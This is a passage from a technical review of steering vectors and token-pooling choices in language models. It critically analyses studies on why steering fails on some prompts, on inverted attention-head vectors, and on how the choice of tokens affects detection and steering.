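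In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) examined the failures in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 of these datasets. They built a vector for each dataset from 250 pairs at layer 13 and tested it on 500 other questions, measuring how much steering changed the gap between the model's scores for the matching and non-matching answers. Steering moved about a third of the examples the wrong way, from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. A random direction would presumably move about half of them the wrong way, so on the worst datasets the vectors were no more reliable than chance.

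They then varied the training prompts. Some had instructions or five worked examples, and some ended before the answer while others included it. Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet no prompt type was clearly better. According to Braun, 29% to 43% of examples were steered the wrong way for every type, and the same datasets tended to be difficult whichever prompt type produced the vector. Evidently, two vectors can be almost at right angles and still steer about equally well. Each presumably contains some of what matters for steering and a lot that does not, but the low cosines could also arise because a model computes different things just before an answer than just after it.

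A shortage of training examples is an unlikely cause. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, steering vectors computed from different random samples of 200 to 500 training examples had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other. But this agreement rules out only random error, because a bias shared by all the examples would appear in every sample.

In the standard format, both texts in a pair contain the same question and options and differ only in the answer token at the end. Topic and prompt length, the obvious candidates for a shared bias, therefore cancel, unlike in the examples of Xenos and colleagues. A shared bias could still come from the answer token itself or from a consistent difference between the options it refers to, for example if the options that match a behaviour tend to be more strongly worded.

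### Agreement among the training pairs

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training examples that predict how well a steering vector works. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference in activations and the final steering vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer examples where steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Their explanation is that a behaviour is hard to steer when the model doesn't represent it with one consistent direction.

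Agreement can also be low simply because the answer letter changes the hidden state more than the behaviour does, even if the behaviour has a perfectly consistent direction. Suppose switching the answer from "B" to "A" moves the hidden state by a vector of length 3, and switching from the non-matching to the matching answer moves it by a vector of length 1 at right angles to the first. If the matching answer is "A" in half the pairs, the letter's effect cancels in the average and leaves only the behaviour's. But each pair's difference has a cosine of only 0.32 with that average, and the differences for two pairs whose matching answers have opposite letters have a cosine of −0.8 with each other.

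The letter can still distort the steering vector if the behaviour component is small. When the letters are assigned at random, 250 pairs typically have an imbalance of about $1/\sqrt{250}$, or 6%, which produces a letter component of about 0.19. This hardly matters if the behaviour component has length 1. If it has length 0.2, the two components are nearly equal, and steering pushes toward "A" or "B" about as strongly as toward the behaviour. Examples whose matching answer is the other letter could then move the wrong way. This would explain why low agreement predicts failure without assuming that the behaviour lacks a direction. Computing agreement only among pairs with the same matching letter would help distinguish the two explanations.

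### Separation between the groups

The other predictor is how well the steering direction separates the two groups of training examples. Braun and colleagues project every hidden state onto the direction and compute

$$d' = \frac{\text{difference between the groups' average projections}}{\text{typical standard deviation within a group}}.$$

Datasets with a higher $d'$ were easier to steer. Braun reports the same pattern for two other directions, one from logistic regression and one from a version of Fisher's method, and concludes that separation matters whichever projection one uses. The evidence from those two directions is weaker because he fitted them to 1,000 hidden states with 4,096 coordinates each and measured separation on the same hidden states. With more coordinates than points, some direction will separate almost any two groups, even groups assigned at random.

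A more serious problem is that $d'$ can't distinguish a concept from a surface property that occurs with it. This is easy to calculate in the sport example.

| Sport texts with the concept | Sport texts without it | Cosine of the difference in means with the concept | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.16 | 6.1 |

The partial skew ruins the direction but leaves $d'$ almost unchanged. The total skew produces the worst direction and by far the highest $d'$. This danger is smaller in Braun and colleagues' matched pairs, where few surface properties can differ, and greater in collections of texts that differ in several ways at once.

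Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, use $d'$ more narrowly, to choose the layer at which to steer. Every layer is compared on the same examples, so a fault in the examples affects the comparison less. The researchers tested five behaviours in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 runs. They instead searched only the layer with the highest $d'$ (5 runs) or the three layers with the highest $d'$ (15 runs), and kept the setting that did best on separate validation questions. The table gives the median share of the full search's improvement that each shortcut achieved.

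| Where the training vectors came from | Highest layer only | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer token | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended, average over the answer | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended, last token before the answer | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended, last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

This saves a lot of computing, but some of the chosen layers were poor, which the medians don't show. For hallucination in Gemma, the multiple-choice score was 0.32 without steering, 0.76 with the best of the three top-ranked layers and 0.96 with the best layer overall. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as trying three layers spaced across the middle of the model. If many layers work nearly as well as the best one, those three might do about as well as the top-ranked ones.

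Hundia and colleagues also tested whether projections can show which individual answers steering has changed successfully. They fed each steered answer back through the unsteered model and checked which side of the midpoint between the two groups its projection fell on. In multiple choice, the correlation between this result and the actual answer was 0.92 to 1.00 for three behaviours. For survival instinct and sycophancy, whose $d'$ was much lower, it ranged from −0.07 to 0.30. In open-ended text, the results were inconsistent across behaviours, models and ways of building the vector. Separation seems useful for choosing among versions of one vector, but much less useful for judging a particular answer.

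### Directions that detect a concept but suppress it

Adding a direction may not have the intended effect, even if the direction detects the concept perfectly. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found directions that score texts with a concept higher than texts without it, but reliably suppress the concept when added. They call these inverted steering vectors. They computed the vectors as differences in means on the outputs of individual attention heads, not on the residual stream.

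They looked for such vectors in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, for corrigibility (here, willingness to accept correction), wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness. In multiple-choice tests, they took the heads with high AUROCs, steered each one separately at more than 40 positive and negative strengths, and discarded strengths that broke the model's answers. For each model-concept pair, they selected the three heads with the largest reversed effects and the three with the largest normal effects, then retested all 90 on new questions. Many of the reversed effects were strong and consistent. One wealth-seeking vector in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less.

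An inverted vector has the wrong effect on average, so reversing its sign makes it useful. This differs from the wrong-way examples of Tan and colleagues, in which a vector works on average but fails on a minority of inputs. The selection procedure picked the most extreme cases, so it doesn't show how common inverted vectors are.

Looking at the head itself can't reveal the inversion. Adding $\alpha v$ to a head's output always raises that output's dot product with $v$, by $\alpha |v|^2$, whatever the model does next. Torop and colleagues therefore look at later heads that also detect the concept. For each later head, with its own concept vector $u$, they compute

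$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{\text{average change in } u \cdot h_{\text{later}} \text{ caused by steering}}{\text{standard deviation of } u \cdot h_{\text{later}} \text{ without steering}}.$$

They fit a line to $\kappa_\alpha$ across strengths and average its slope over the later heads. A positive average means that steering makes the later heads respond as if the concept were present, and a negative one as if it were absent. This score distinguished inverted from normal vectors with an AUROC of 0.91, and its sign alone classified 82% of them correctly. Computing the score requires no generated text, since they take the measurement at the last token of the question.

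They then used the score to correct Inference-Time Intervention, a method that selects the heads with the best detection and adds all of their vectors with the same sign. Reversing the vectors with negative scores improved open-ended steering in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. All three failures were in Qwen. This is good evidence that heads selected by detection alone often include some that work against the goal.

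Torop and colleagues present the later heads' responses as a symptom of inversion, not its cause. One possible cause is a head that corrects for too much of something. A thermostat's "too warm" signal reliably indicates a warm room, but forcing it on makes the room colder. If a head similarly responds to a concept by reducing it, its output will correlate with the concept, even though steering assumes that such output promotes the concept. Neither centring nor cleaner data would fix this, because the problem would not come from outlier dimensions or faulty examples.

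It is unclear how much this matters for vectors added to the residual stream. Each head adds its output to that stream, so a difference in means there could include contributions from both normal and inverted heads, some of which may partly cancel.

### Why one vector affects prompts differently

For a small step, the effect of steering on a particular prompt is approximately

$$\text{effect} = \alpha\, g \cdot v,$$

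where $g$ is the gradient, which records how sensitive the behaviour is to each coordinate on that prompt. The prompt moves the wrong way if $g \cdot v$ is negative. This can happen because $v$ contains something it shouldn't or because $g$ changes between prompts, and the two can combine.

Suppose the behaviour's sensitivity to the concept coordinate is always 1, but its sensitivity to the sport coordinate is 0.5 on some prompts and −0.5 on others. The contaminated vector (1, 2.4) then has an effect of 1 + 2.4 × 0.5 = 2.2 on the first group and 1 − 2.4 × 0.5 = −0.2 on the second, so it helps strongly on some prompts and backfires slightly on others. Removing the sport component makes the effect 1 on every prompt. Cleaning the vector can therefore fix examples that were steered the wrong way, even when sensitivity to the sport coordinate varies between prompts. But if the sensitivity to the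 concept coordinate itself changes sign, no fixed vector will work on every prompt.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that differences between prompts are unavoidable and that better vectors can't fully remove them. They begin with $v_d = r_c - r$, the difference between a representation that would express the concept and the prompt's current one. They assume this difference is a sum of contributions from many concepts whose directions overlap. Each contribution has a part along $v_d$ and a part perpendicular to it. Since the contributions add up to $v_d$, the perpendicular parts must sum to zero.

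A steering vector built from many examples won't match $v_d$ exactly for any one prompt. Gao and colleagues treat the part of the steering vector along $v_d$ as movement along the axis of a cylinder, and summarise the remaining deviation by its position in a plane across the cylinder. In some sectors of that plane, the deviation adds to the target concept and steering works early. In others, competing concepts dominate and the target concept appears late or never. They prove that if there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same $v_d$. In that case, $v_d$ and the steering vector don't determine which sector a prompt falls into.

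The argument that concepts must overlap is correct, because three concepts can't all be at right angles in two dimensions. But the overlap may be small, since huge numbers of directions can be nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. Experiments are needed to measure how much concepts interfere.

Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B. In one experiment, they gradually shrank the part of the steering vector orthogonal to each prompt's $v_d$. As they predicted, the target concept then appeared only at higher steering strengths, and the text also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. However, this also shortened the whole vector. If its cosine with $v_d$ is 0.3, removing the orthogonal part leaves 30% of its length, and under almost any theory a shorter vector would need a higher strength to produce either effect. Restoring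 the original length would have made the test fairer.

In another experiment, they optimised vectors for single prompts, mapped how well steering worked in different directions around the axis, and found favourable and unfavourable sectors. This is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any smooth function with a slope in the plane rises on one side of the starting point and falls on the other. The distinctive claim is that the favourable side differs between prompts in ways that $v_d$ doesn't capture. Consistent with this, the similarity of two prompts' $v_d$ had almost no correlation (−0.034) with the similarity of the strengths at which the concept appeared. But noisy measurements or a poor estimate of $v_d$ could also explain this.

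The hypothesis conflicts less with the work on separation than Gao and colleagues suggest. They object that separation doesn't consistently predict steering success, but they also expect steering to have a measurable effect on average and unpredictable effects on individual examples. That is close to what Hundia and colleagues found in open-ended text. A better way to test whether contaminated vectors or differences between prompts explain the examples that move the wrong way would be to clean a vector and count those examples before and after. Xenos and colleagues report average scores, which don't show how many examples moved the wrong way.

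### The length of the hidden state

A fixed steering strength can also produce different effects because hidden states differ in length. Layers rescale each hidden state before reading it, so what matters is largely how far steering rotates it. If a step of length $\alpha$ is at right angles to a hidden state of length $R$, it rotates the hidden state by an angle $\phi$ with

$$\tan\phi = \alpha / R.$$

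A step of 10 rotates a hidden state of length 20 by 27°, but rotates one of length 100 by only 6°. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations give the first token's hidden state a length of nearly 3,000, so the same step would rotate it by about 0.2°.

This is why Xenos and colleagues make the step a fraction of the length of each token's hidden state. At a fraction of 0.6, a step at right angles to the hidden state rotates it by 31°, whatever its length. The drawback is that tokens with massive activations get very large steps. At that first token, the step would be about 1,800 long, while the hidden state's ordinary coordinates are around 0.5.

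Equal rotations also don't imply equal changes in content. With a shared offset of length 10 and content of length 1, a step as long as the content rotates the hidden state by less than 6°. In a layer with the same content but no offset, the same step rotates the hidden state by 45° if it is perpendicular to the content.

Differences in hidden-state length can easily explain why steering is strong on one prompt and weak on another. By themselves, they can't explain why a small step moves a prompt the wrong way, because dividing an effect by a length doesn't change its sign. A large step can move a prompt the wrong way because rescaling also shrinks the existing content. Suppose a hidden state has length 10 and steering adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. The new length is 11.2, so rescaling multiplies the existing content by 0.89. If the step adds 0.25 to the score gap between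 the matching and non-matching answers, the final gaps are as follows:

| Gap before steering | Gap after steering | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.80 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 1.12 | +0.12 |
| −4 | −3.35 | +0.65 |

The first prompt counts as a wrong-way example because the model already strongly favoured the matching answer and steering diluted that preference. The vector contains nothing unintended, and all three prompts are equally sensitive to it. If this happens often in real models, wrong-way examples should be concentrated among prompts with large positive gaps before steering, and should be rarer at lower steering strengths. If the vector were instead contaminated by an answer letter, wrong-way examples would be concentrated among prompts whose matching answer is the other letter.

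## How the choice of tokens changes the direction

A text of 100 tokens has 100 hidden states at each layer, so anyone who builds a direction must choose which of them to use. Even with the same texts, model, layer and formula, using only the last token's hidden state can give a different direction from averaging all 100.

### What each pooling rule keeps and loses

The last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text, but the model computes it to help predict what comes next, so it need not keep much of the earlier text. The state also depends on which token is last. If one group of texts ends in full stops and the other in question marks, the difference between the groups' mean last-token states includes the full effect of that punctuation difference.

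Averaging over all the tokens in a 100-token text uses evidence from the whole text and reduces the weight of the closing punctuation to 1%. But the average also includes early tokens that come before any sign of the concept, and the first token, whose massive activation makes the average depend on the text's length. Averaging over a window, such as the last 16 tokens, excludes the first token of any longer text but gives the final punctuation mark about 6% of the weight.

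Max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens, so one strong mention of a concept can be enough to affect the result. If the first token has a massive positive value in some coordinate, max pooling keeps that value and discards every other token's value there, while a massive negative value is ignored. Text length also affects the result, even in ordinary coordinates, because a longer text has more chances to reach a high value. If the values are independent and normally distributed, the maximum averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 tokens and 3.0 for 500.

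Chat models add template tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends. Last-token pooling often reads one of these tokens, which is the same in every prompt, so closing punctuation has less effect. Mean pooling includes them in the average. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that template tokens made up 53% of their training examples on high-stakes situations, and excluded those tokens.

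One of their prompt pairs shows what could go wrong if the average included the template tokens. Both prompts have 31 template tokens, but the high-stakes prompt has 24 other tokens and the low-stakes one has 19. Averaging over all tokens would shrink the contrast between the ordinary tokens to about 0.41 of its size and add 0.056 times the gap between an average ordinary token and an average template token. If that gap is ten times as long as the contrast, the added part would be 0.56 times the original contrast, which is more than the 0.41 that remains. So if high-stakes prompts tend to be longer, the direction would partly measure length, even without any massive activation.

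### Four neighbouring tokens and 512 concepts

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) reports what is probably the cleanest test of token choice. The test covered 512 concepts in five classes. For each concept, half of the prompts began with an instruction, such as to play someone who is afraid of marriage, and the other half had no instruction of this kind. Every prompt ended with the same four template tokens: a marker that opens the assistant's header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The researchers built vectors from each of these tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many concepts the vectors could steer the model toward.

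| Token read | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

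All four tokens come after the whole text, so each could reflect all of it. Moving from one to the next doesn't change the topic, length or punctuation of the examples, yet it cuts the success rate for fears from 74.5% to 9.3%. Presumably the model gathers different information at each token. No token is best for everything, since the opening marker works best for fears and worst for moods.

The last row shows the remedy Davarmanesh and colleagues propose, which is to read, at each layer, whichever of the four tokens attends most to the prefix. Picking the best single token for each class with hindsight would average 73.5%, so much of the gain over the opening marker's 61.3% comes from letting the token vary by class. But for experts, changing tokens between layers gave 78.6%, far above any fixed choice. They also tried reading the token whose hidden state the prefix changed most, which helped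 less. They suspect that such changes can reflect a shift in position, because the prefix moves every later token along. These figures come from a nonlinear method of extracting directions, but they saw similar trends with differences in means.

### Detection in long passages

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, such as academic tone, toxicity and hedging. It used versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B without chat training. Most passages had 300 to 500 tokens. The main measure was how well the pooled vectors separated passages with a concept from passages without it.

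| Pooling rule | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average of four quarter-averages | 0.7799 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.7700 |
| Mean after scaling each hidden state to length 1 | 0.7692 |
| Mean of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 0.7684 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.7659 |
| One random token | 0.7649 |
| Last token | 0.7640 |
| Mean of the last 4 tokens | 0.7597 |
| Largest value in each coordinate | 0.7475 |
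| First token | 0.5018 |

Using the first token gives chance performance because it is the same start marker in every passage. A random token works as well as the last one, which suggests that most of these concepts, if the models represent them at all, can be detected throughout a passage.

The winning rule splits a passage into four roughly equal parts, averages each part, and then averages the four results. If the parts are exactly equal, this is the same as the plain mean. In a 401-token passage, each token's weight is within about 2% of its weight in the plain mean. Yet the gap between these two rules (0.0099) is larger than the gap between the plain mean and the last token (0.0060). Two concepts have much shorter texts, where the four parts can be quite uneven, and this might explain some of the gap. Otherwise, it seems the averages can move by about 0.01 for reasons that have little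 to do with pooling.

The last token seems to do worse on some concepts. On concepts of medium difficulty, the winning rule beat it by 0.042 to 0.113. In the overall ranking, the last token came 8.4 places below the winning rule, just past the benchmark's significance threshold of 8.1. It came 6.2 places below the plain mean, which is within the threshold.

Several concepts scored well below chance (0.5), including causation (0.39) and hedging (0.41). With about 1,400 passages per concept, 0.39 is too low to be random variation. For these concepts, the negative passages are rewrites of the positive ones with the relevant words removed. If cross-validation puts a passage in the test set and its rewrite in the training set, the detector has learned the opposite label for almost the same text. That would push scores below 0.5 under any pooling rule, whether or not the model represents the concept,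 so the low scores don't establish Agarwal's conclusion that the models hardly represent these concepts at the chosen layers.

Agarwal also reports that how a direction is constructed matters about nine times as much as pooling. Averaged over all the pooling rules, a difference in means scored 0.7373 and a version of representation engineering, another way of building directions, scored 0.5908. But Agarwal's ratio compares a poor construction method with a reasonable pooling rule, so it would change with other alternatives. Logistic regression scored 0.7313, only 0.006 below the difference in means, while reading the first token instead of the last lowers the score by 0.26.

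Good detection rarely led to strong steering. Two rules based on attention ranked second and third at detection, but their steering effects were near zero or negative in several models. However, the steering test was weak because it used only ten prompts for each combination of rule and concept. Agarwal also steered at the layer that had worked best for detection with mean pooling. In Llama this was layer 31 of 32, which leaves very little computation after the vector is added.

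### States just before a behaviour

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) measured steering directly in chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with 20 targets that included mentioning coffee, sounding angry, using many emojis and refusing to answer. The researchers varied the source texts and the tokens whose hidden states they used, but always steered by adding a vector during generation. For the emoji target, a prompt contains a question and an instruction to use emojis, and an answer is a reply full of emojis. The table gives the share of outputs that showed the target and stayed readable, averaged over the models and four kinds of target.

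| Source text | Last token | Mean of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Directions taken from answers alone worked worst on average, even though the answers are the texts that display the behaviour. Ye and colleagues attribute this to what the model is about to do at each point in the text. At the end of an emoji prompt, for example, it is about to write an emoji-heavy reply, whereas at the end of the answer it has finished. Averaging over the prompt and answer works fairly well because many tokens in an emoji-heavy answer come just before another emoji.

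To test this more closely, they wrote sources that stop in mid-sentence. One gives an instruction to mention dogs and three example answers that do, then ends with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". Reading the last token of such sources gave success rates of 0.389 in Llama, 0.640 in Qwen and 0.625 in Gemma, compared with 0.298, 0.527 and 0.551 for the mean. When they kept the examples but dropped the instruction, the last token gave only 0.160, 0.201 and 0.281, slightly less than the mean in every model. Those texts also stop right before the word "dog", so stopping there is evidently not enough, and an explicit instruction seems to matter at least as much.

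Another experiment used 16 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, which are finished once the answer appears. Steering vectors taken from text that stopped before the answer worked far better than vectors from text that included it. But the two kinds of text also differed in other ways. The text that stopped early had an instruction, examples or both, and Ye and colleagues read only its last token. The text with answers contained only a pair such as "big" and "small", and Ye and colleagues averaged over all its tokens. Reading one token before the answer and one after it in the same prompt would have been a cleaner comparison.

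They also checked whether the answer-based vectors work because they contain the same direction as the prompt-based ones. From each answer-based vector $v$, they removed the part along a direction $u$ taken from states just before the behaviour:

$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{|u|^2}\,u.$$

| Source of $v$ (mean of all tokens) | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | 0.231 → 0.149 | 0.527 → 0.334 | 0.521 → 0.305 |
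| Answer only | 0.119 → 0.087 | 0.193 → 0.123 | 0.281 → 0.208 |

The vectors clearly share something useful, but the shared part may not represent preparation. Ye and colleagues built $u$ with the construction method that steered best overall, so $u$ is probably a good direction for the behaviour itself, and removing it should weaken any vector for that behaviour. The reverse test, removing an answer-based direction from a prompt-based vector, would help to show whether the shared part represents preparation or the behaviour itself.

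### Tail subtraction

Hidden states just before a behaviour also reflect the question and the half-finished sentence. Ye and colleagues therefore used what they call tail subtraction. They ran the ending of each prompt without the instruction or examples, then subtracted its last-token state from that of the full prompt. The two states were often similar, with cosines of 0.55 in Llama, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.82 in Qwen. The next table gives success rates for vectors made by averaging either the full-prompt states or the differences.

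| Model | Target examples only | Minus neutral examples | Minus matched endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |
| Gemma | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |

The poor results in the first column are expected from the algebra, because a one-class mean keeps the shared offset. Subtracting neutral examples already cancels that offset, so the further gain must come from something else, most likely closer matching. Both texts in a pair end with the same question and unfinished reply, so the effects of the final word and the local topic cancel within each pair.

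The full prompt doesn't completely match the ending alone, because it is much longer and contains an instruction. The vector will include whatever the last token encodes about those differences. Judging by the results, this does little harm, at least when one reads only the last token.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Agarwal finds that the mean does slightly better than the last token, while Ye and colleagues get their best result in the main comparison from the last token. But a chat model is about to reply at the last token of a prompt, whereas a benchmark passage's last token is only where the excerpt ends. The benchmark's passages are more like the sources in Ye and colleagues' table that include answers. Among those sources, the mean does much better than the last token for prompts with answers and slightly worse for answers alone. Neither study finds a large advantage for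 the last token of a finished text.

The studies also chose layers differently. Agarwal used one layer per model, selected by how well mean-pooled states detected the concepts. This could favour the mean, and it is a poor guide to where to steer. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, high-stakes situations and sycophancy were easiest to detect at layers 20 and 19, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10. Ye and colleagues searched over source layers, steering layers and strengths, and reported the best score for each source. This treats the sources equally but inflates their scores. When they chose the settings on separate questions, the last token of a prompt still scored 0.198 to 0.287 higher than the mean of an answer.

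That check doesn't settle whether to use the last token of a prompt or the mean over the prompt and its answer, which score closer together. In Gemma, the last token scored 0.586 and the mean 0.521, averaged over five ways of constructing a vector. The whole gap comes from one method, a principal-component method that uses no negative examples, where the last token scored 0.430 and the mean 0.102. Over the other four methods, both average 0.626. With an ordinary difference in means, the prompt with its answer scores slightly higher than the last token, 0.786 compared with 0.767, while the answer alone scores only 0.324. For that method, including the prompt may matter more than choosing between the last token and the mean.

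The size of the effect also depends on which language model grades the outputs. A second grader, Gemma-3-27B, was much more lenient. Directions from the last token of a prompt averaged 0.84 and those from the mean of an answer averaged 0.63, compared with 0.48 and 0.20 under the original grader. The last token still scored higher, but the ratio between the two scores fell from 2.4 to 1.3.

### Where the concept appears in the text

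Whether a concept is spread across a text or concentrated in a few tokens seems to predict which tokens work best for detecting it. Bajwa and Poesio trained detectors on one kind of text and tested them on another. A conversation can become high-stakes at any point, and the detectors of high stakes that used every token had AUROCs of 0.737 to 0.774, against 0.686 and 0.687 for those that used only the last. The sycophantic and honest replies shared a template, such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in", and differed mainly in the final word. For sycophancy, a difference in means over last tokens did best, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the two mean-pooled detectors did worst. Bajwa and Poesio didn't steer with any last-token direction, so it is unknown whether the best sycophancy detector would also have been the best steering vector.

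Mean pooling is well suited to measuring how much of a text concerns a topic. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) classified sentences from company reports and news by whether they concerned environmental, social or governance issues. The last token worked best for environmental sentences and max pooling for the other two. They then mixed relevant and irrelevant sentences into ten-sentence paragraphs. Scores from mean pooling had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.93 with the number of relevant sentences, compared with 0.61 to 0.89 for the method that had best classified single sentences for each model and topic. This is expected, because a linear score of the mean rises roughly in proportion to the share of relevant tokens, while a maximum may hardly change after one strong sentence.

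Mean-pooling also works better than using the last token in language steering, though perhaps for a less general reason. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Kirtane and Huang, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems in 12 languages, preceded by worked examples in English. The steering vectors were computed from English problems and their translations. Average accuracy was 61.0% without steering, 65.9% with mean-pooled vectors and 59.9% with last-token vectors. Random vectors scaled to the length of the mean-pooled ones reached 62.4%.

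Kirtane and Huang blame the last token's sensitivity to position and closing punctuation, but they didn't test this. Their source texts suggest a simpler explanation. The two versions of each problem had questions in different languages but the same English reasoning, followed by the answer, so the text just before the last token was almost identical. A vector taken from the last token would contain little information about language even if punctuation had no effect.

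### Final states and pooled outputs in Mamba

Mamba updates an internal state at every token, so one might use the final state to summarize a text. *Lost in State Space* reports a mean cosine of 0.9999 for final states and 0.453 for averaged token outputs. The two differ in more than pooling, because the model computes its outputs from the state through a further learned transformation.

The averaged outputs had a mean cosine of 0.9966 on a standard set of sentence pairs, so the figure of 0.453 doesn't hold for other texts. Many of those pairs are related in meaning, but that can hardly explain such a large change. The outputs at the end of each 32-token block, which are closer to last-token pooling, had a mean cosine of 0.9999 on the same pairs. Yet they matched human similarity ratings better than the averaged outputs, with a rank correlation of 0.316 against 0.236. As in the algebra of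 a shared offset, cosines within a tiny range can still rank pairs usefully.

Final states also contain more information than their cosines suggest. A classifier trained on them recognised the sentiment of film reviews with 79.0% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for averaged outputs, but on a grammar test it gave every sentence the same label. A mean cosine near 1 therefore does not reliably show whether a pooling rule has discarded the content.

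### Are sink tokens the cause?

None of these studies shows that attention sinks are the reason one pooling rule beats another. Bajwa and Poesio removed template tokens but don't report a comparison with the tokens left in. Davarmanesh and colleagues compared template tokens without measuring which, if any, were attention sinks.

The nearest evidence comes from two of Agarwal's rules for averaging hidden states. Scaling every hidden state to length 1 before averaging stops a first token with a very large norm from dominating. Averaging only over nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs leaves out the start marker and all punctuation. If sink tokens usually spoiled the mean, at least one of these changes should have helped, but both scored slightly lower than the plain mean (0.7692 and 0.7684, against 0.7700).

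The conditions favored the plain mean, though. Most passages were long and similar in length, so the first token's weight in the mean was small and fairly constant. Agarwal describes the detector as a logistic probe, which can give a noisy coordinate little weight, whereas a steering vector built from a difference in means would keep it. The layer used for Llama was also close to the output, and at least one other model, Qwen3 8B, cancels its massive activations in its last two layers.

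A direct test would compare three differences in means, all computed from the same texts at the same middle layer. The first would average all tokens, the second would leave out every token with a massive activation, and the third would leave out the same number of random tokens. Repeating the test with groups of texts that match in length and groups that don't would show whether the sink tokens cause the problem. If they do, leaving them out should improve steering mainly when the lengths differ.

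## Training losses computed on hidden states

A loss changes the model at every training step, whereas a steering vector is fixed once built. Training lowers the loss in whatever way is easiest. A cosine loss that pulls matching texts together can fall in two ways: the parts of their hidden states that encode content can move closer, or the offset shared by all hidden states can grow until every pair has high cosine similarity. Only a few experiments help show which happens in practice.

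### Pairs that look identical before training

Bongard is a language model that answers a question by giving a probability to each answer on a supplied list, without writing any text. Ding, Jin and Ji (*Bongard*, 2026) wanted related texts, such as a search query and the passage that answers it, to have similar hidden states. Before choosing a loss, they compared the hidden states at the marker that ends each question.

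| Pairs | Raw cosine, true / unrelated | Centred cosine, true / unrelated | Partner found among 256 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 1.000 / 0.996 | 0.86 / 0.02 | 93.0% |
| Multiple-choice question and a yes/no question about its correct option | 0.995 / 0.993 | 0.46 / −0.01 | 28.9% |
| Query and passage | 0.950 / 0.947 | 0.23 / −0.01 | 11.3% |
| Question and the content of its answer | 0.936 / 0.929 | 0.30 / 0.05 | 0.8% |

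The last column uses centred states, and the raw cosines predict it poorly. Questions and answers have the largest raw-cosine gap between true and unrelated pairs, but matching them by hidden state almost never finds the right partner.

For the multiple-choice pairs, $1-\cos$ was 0.0051 for true pairs and 0.0071 for unrelated ones, so a loss that only raised the cosine of true pairs could fall by at most 0.0051. The two sides of a pair have different formats and therefore different average states. Comparing the raw and centred figures suggests that this difference in averages accounts for roughly 0.0028 of the 0.0051. Training could remove the difference without bringing any text closer to its own partner than to the others.

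Ding and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the gradient from a plain cosine loss would go toward making every state more collinear. This is plausible, but the cosines alone don't establish it, because the result also depends on how similarly each weight update affects different texts. Training with the plain loss and measuring the offset would show whether they are right.

Centring also has limits. The model answered these multiple-choice questions with 99.6% accuracy, but its centred state was closer to the state for a yes/no question about a wrong option (0.54) than to the state for one about the correct option (0.46). All three questions concern the same evidence, which apparently affects the hidden state at this marker more than the answer does.

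### Centring and contrast

The loss that Ding and colleagues chose combines two changes. They subtract the batch average from each side of the pairs and rescale the results to length 1, which gives vectors $s_i$ and $t_i$ for pair $i$. For related content, they then minimise

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_i \cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_i \cdot t_j/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.1,$$

along with the same expression with the two sides exchanged. This contrastive loss is low only when each text is closer to its partner than to the other texts in the batch. A second term, for the multiple-choice questions, pulls each one toward the yes/no question about the correct option and away from one about a wrong option.

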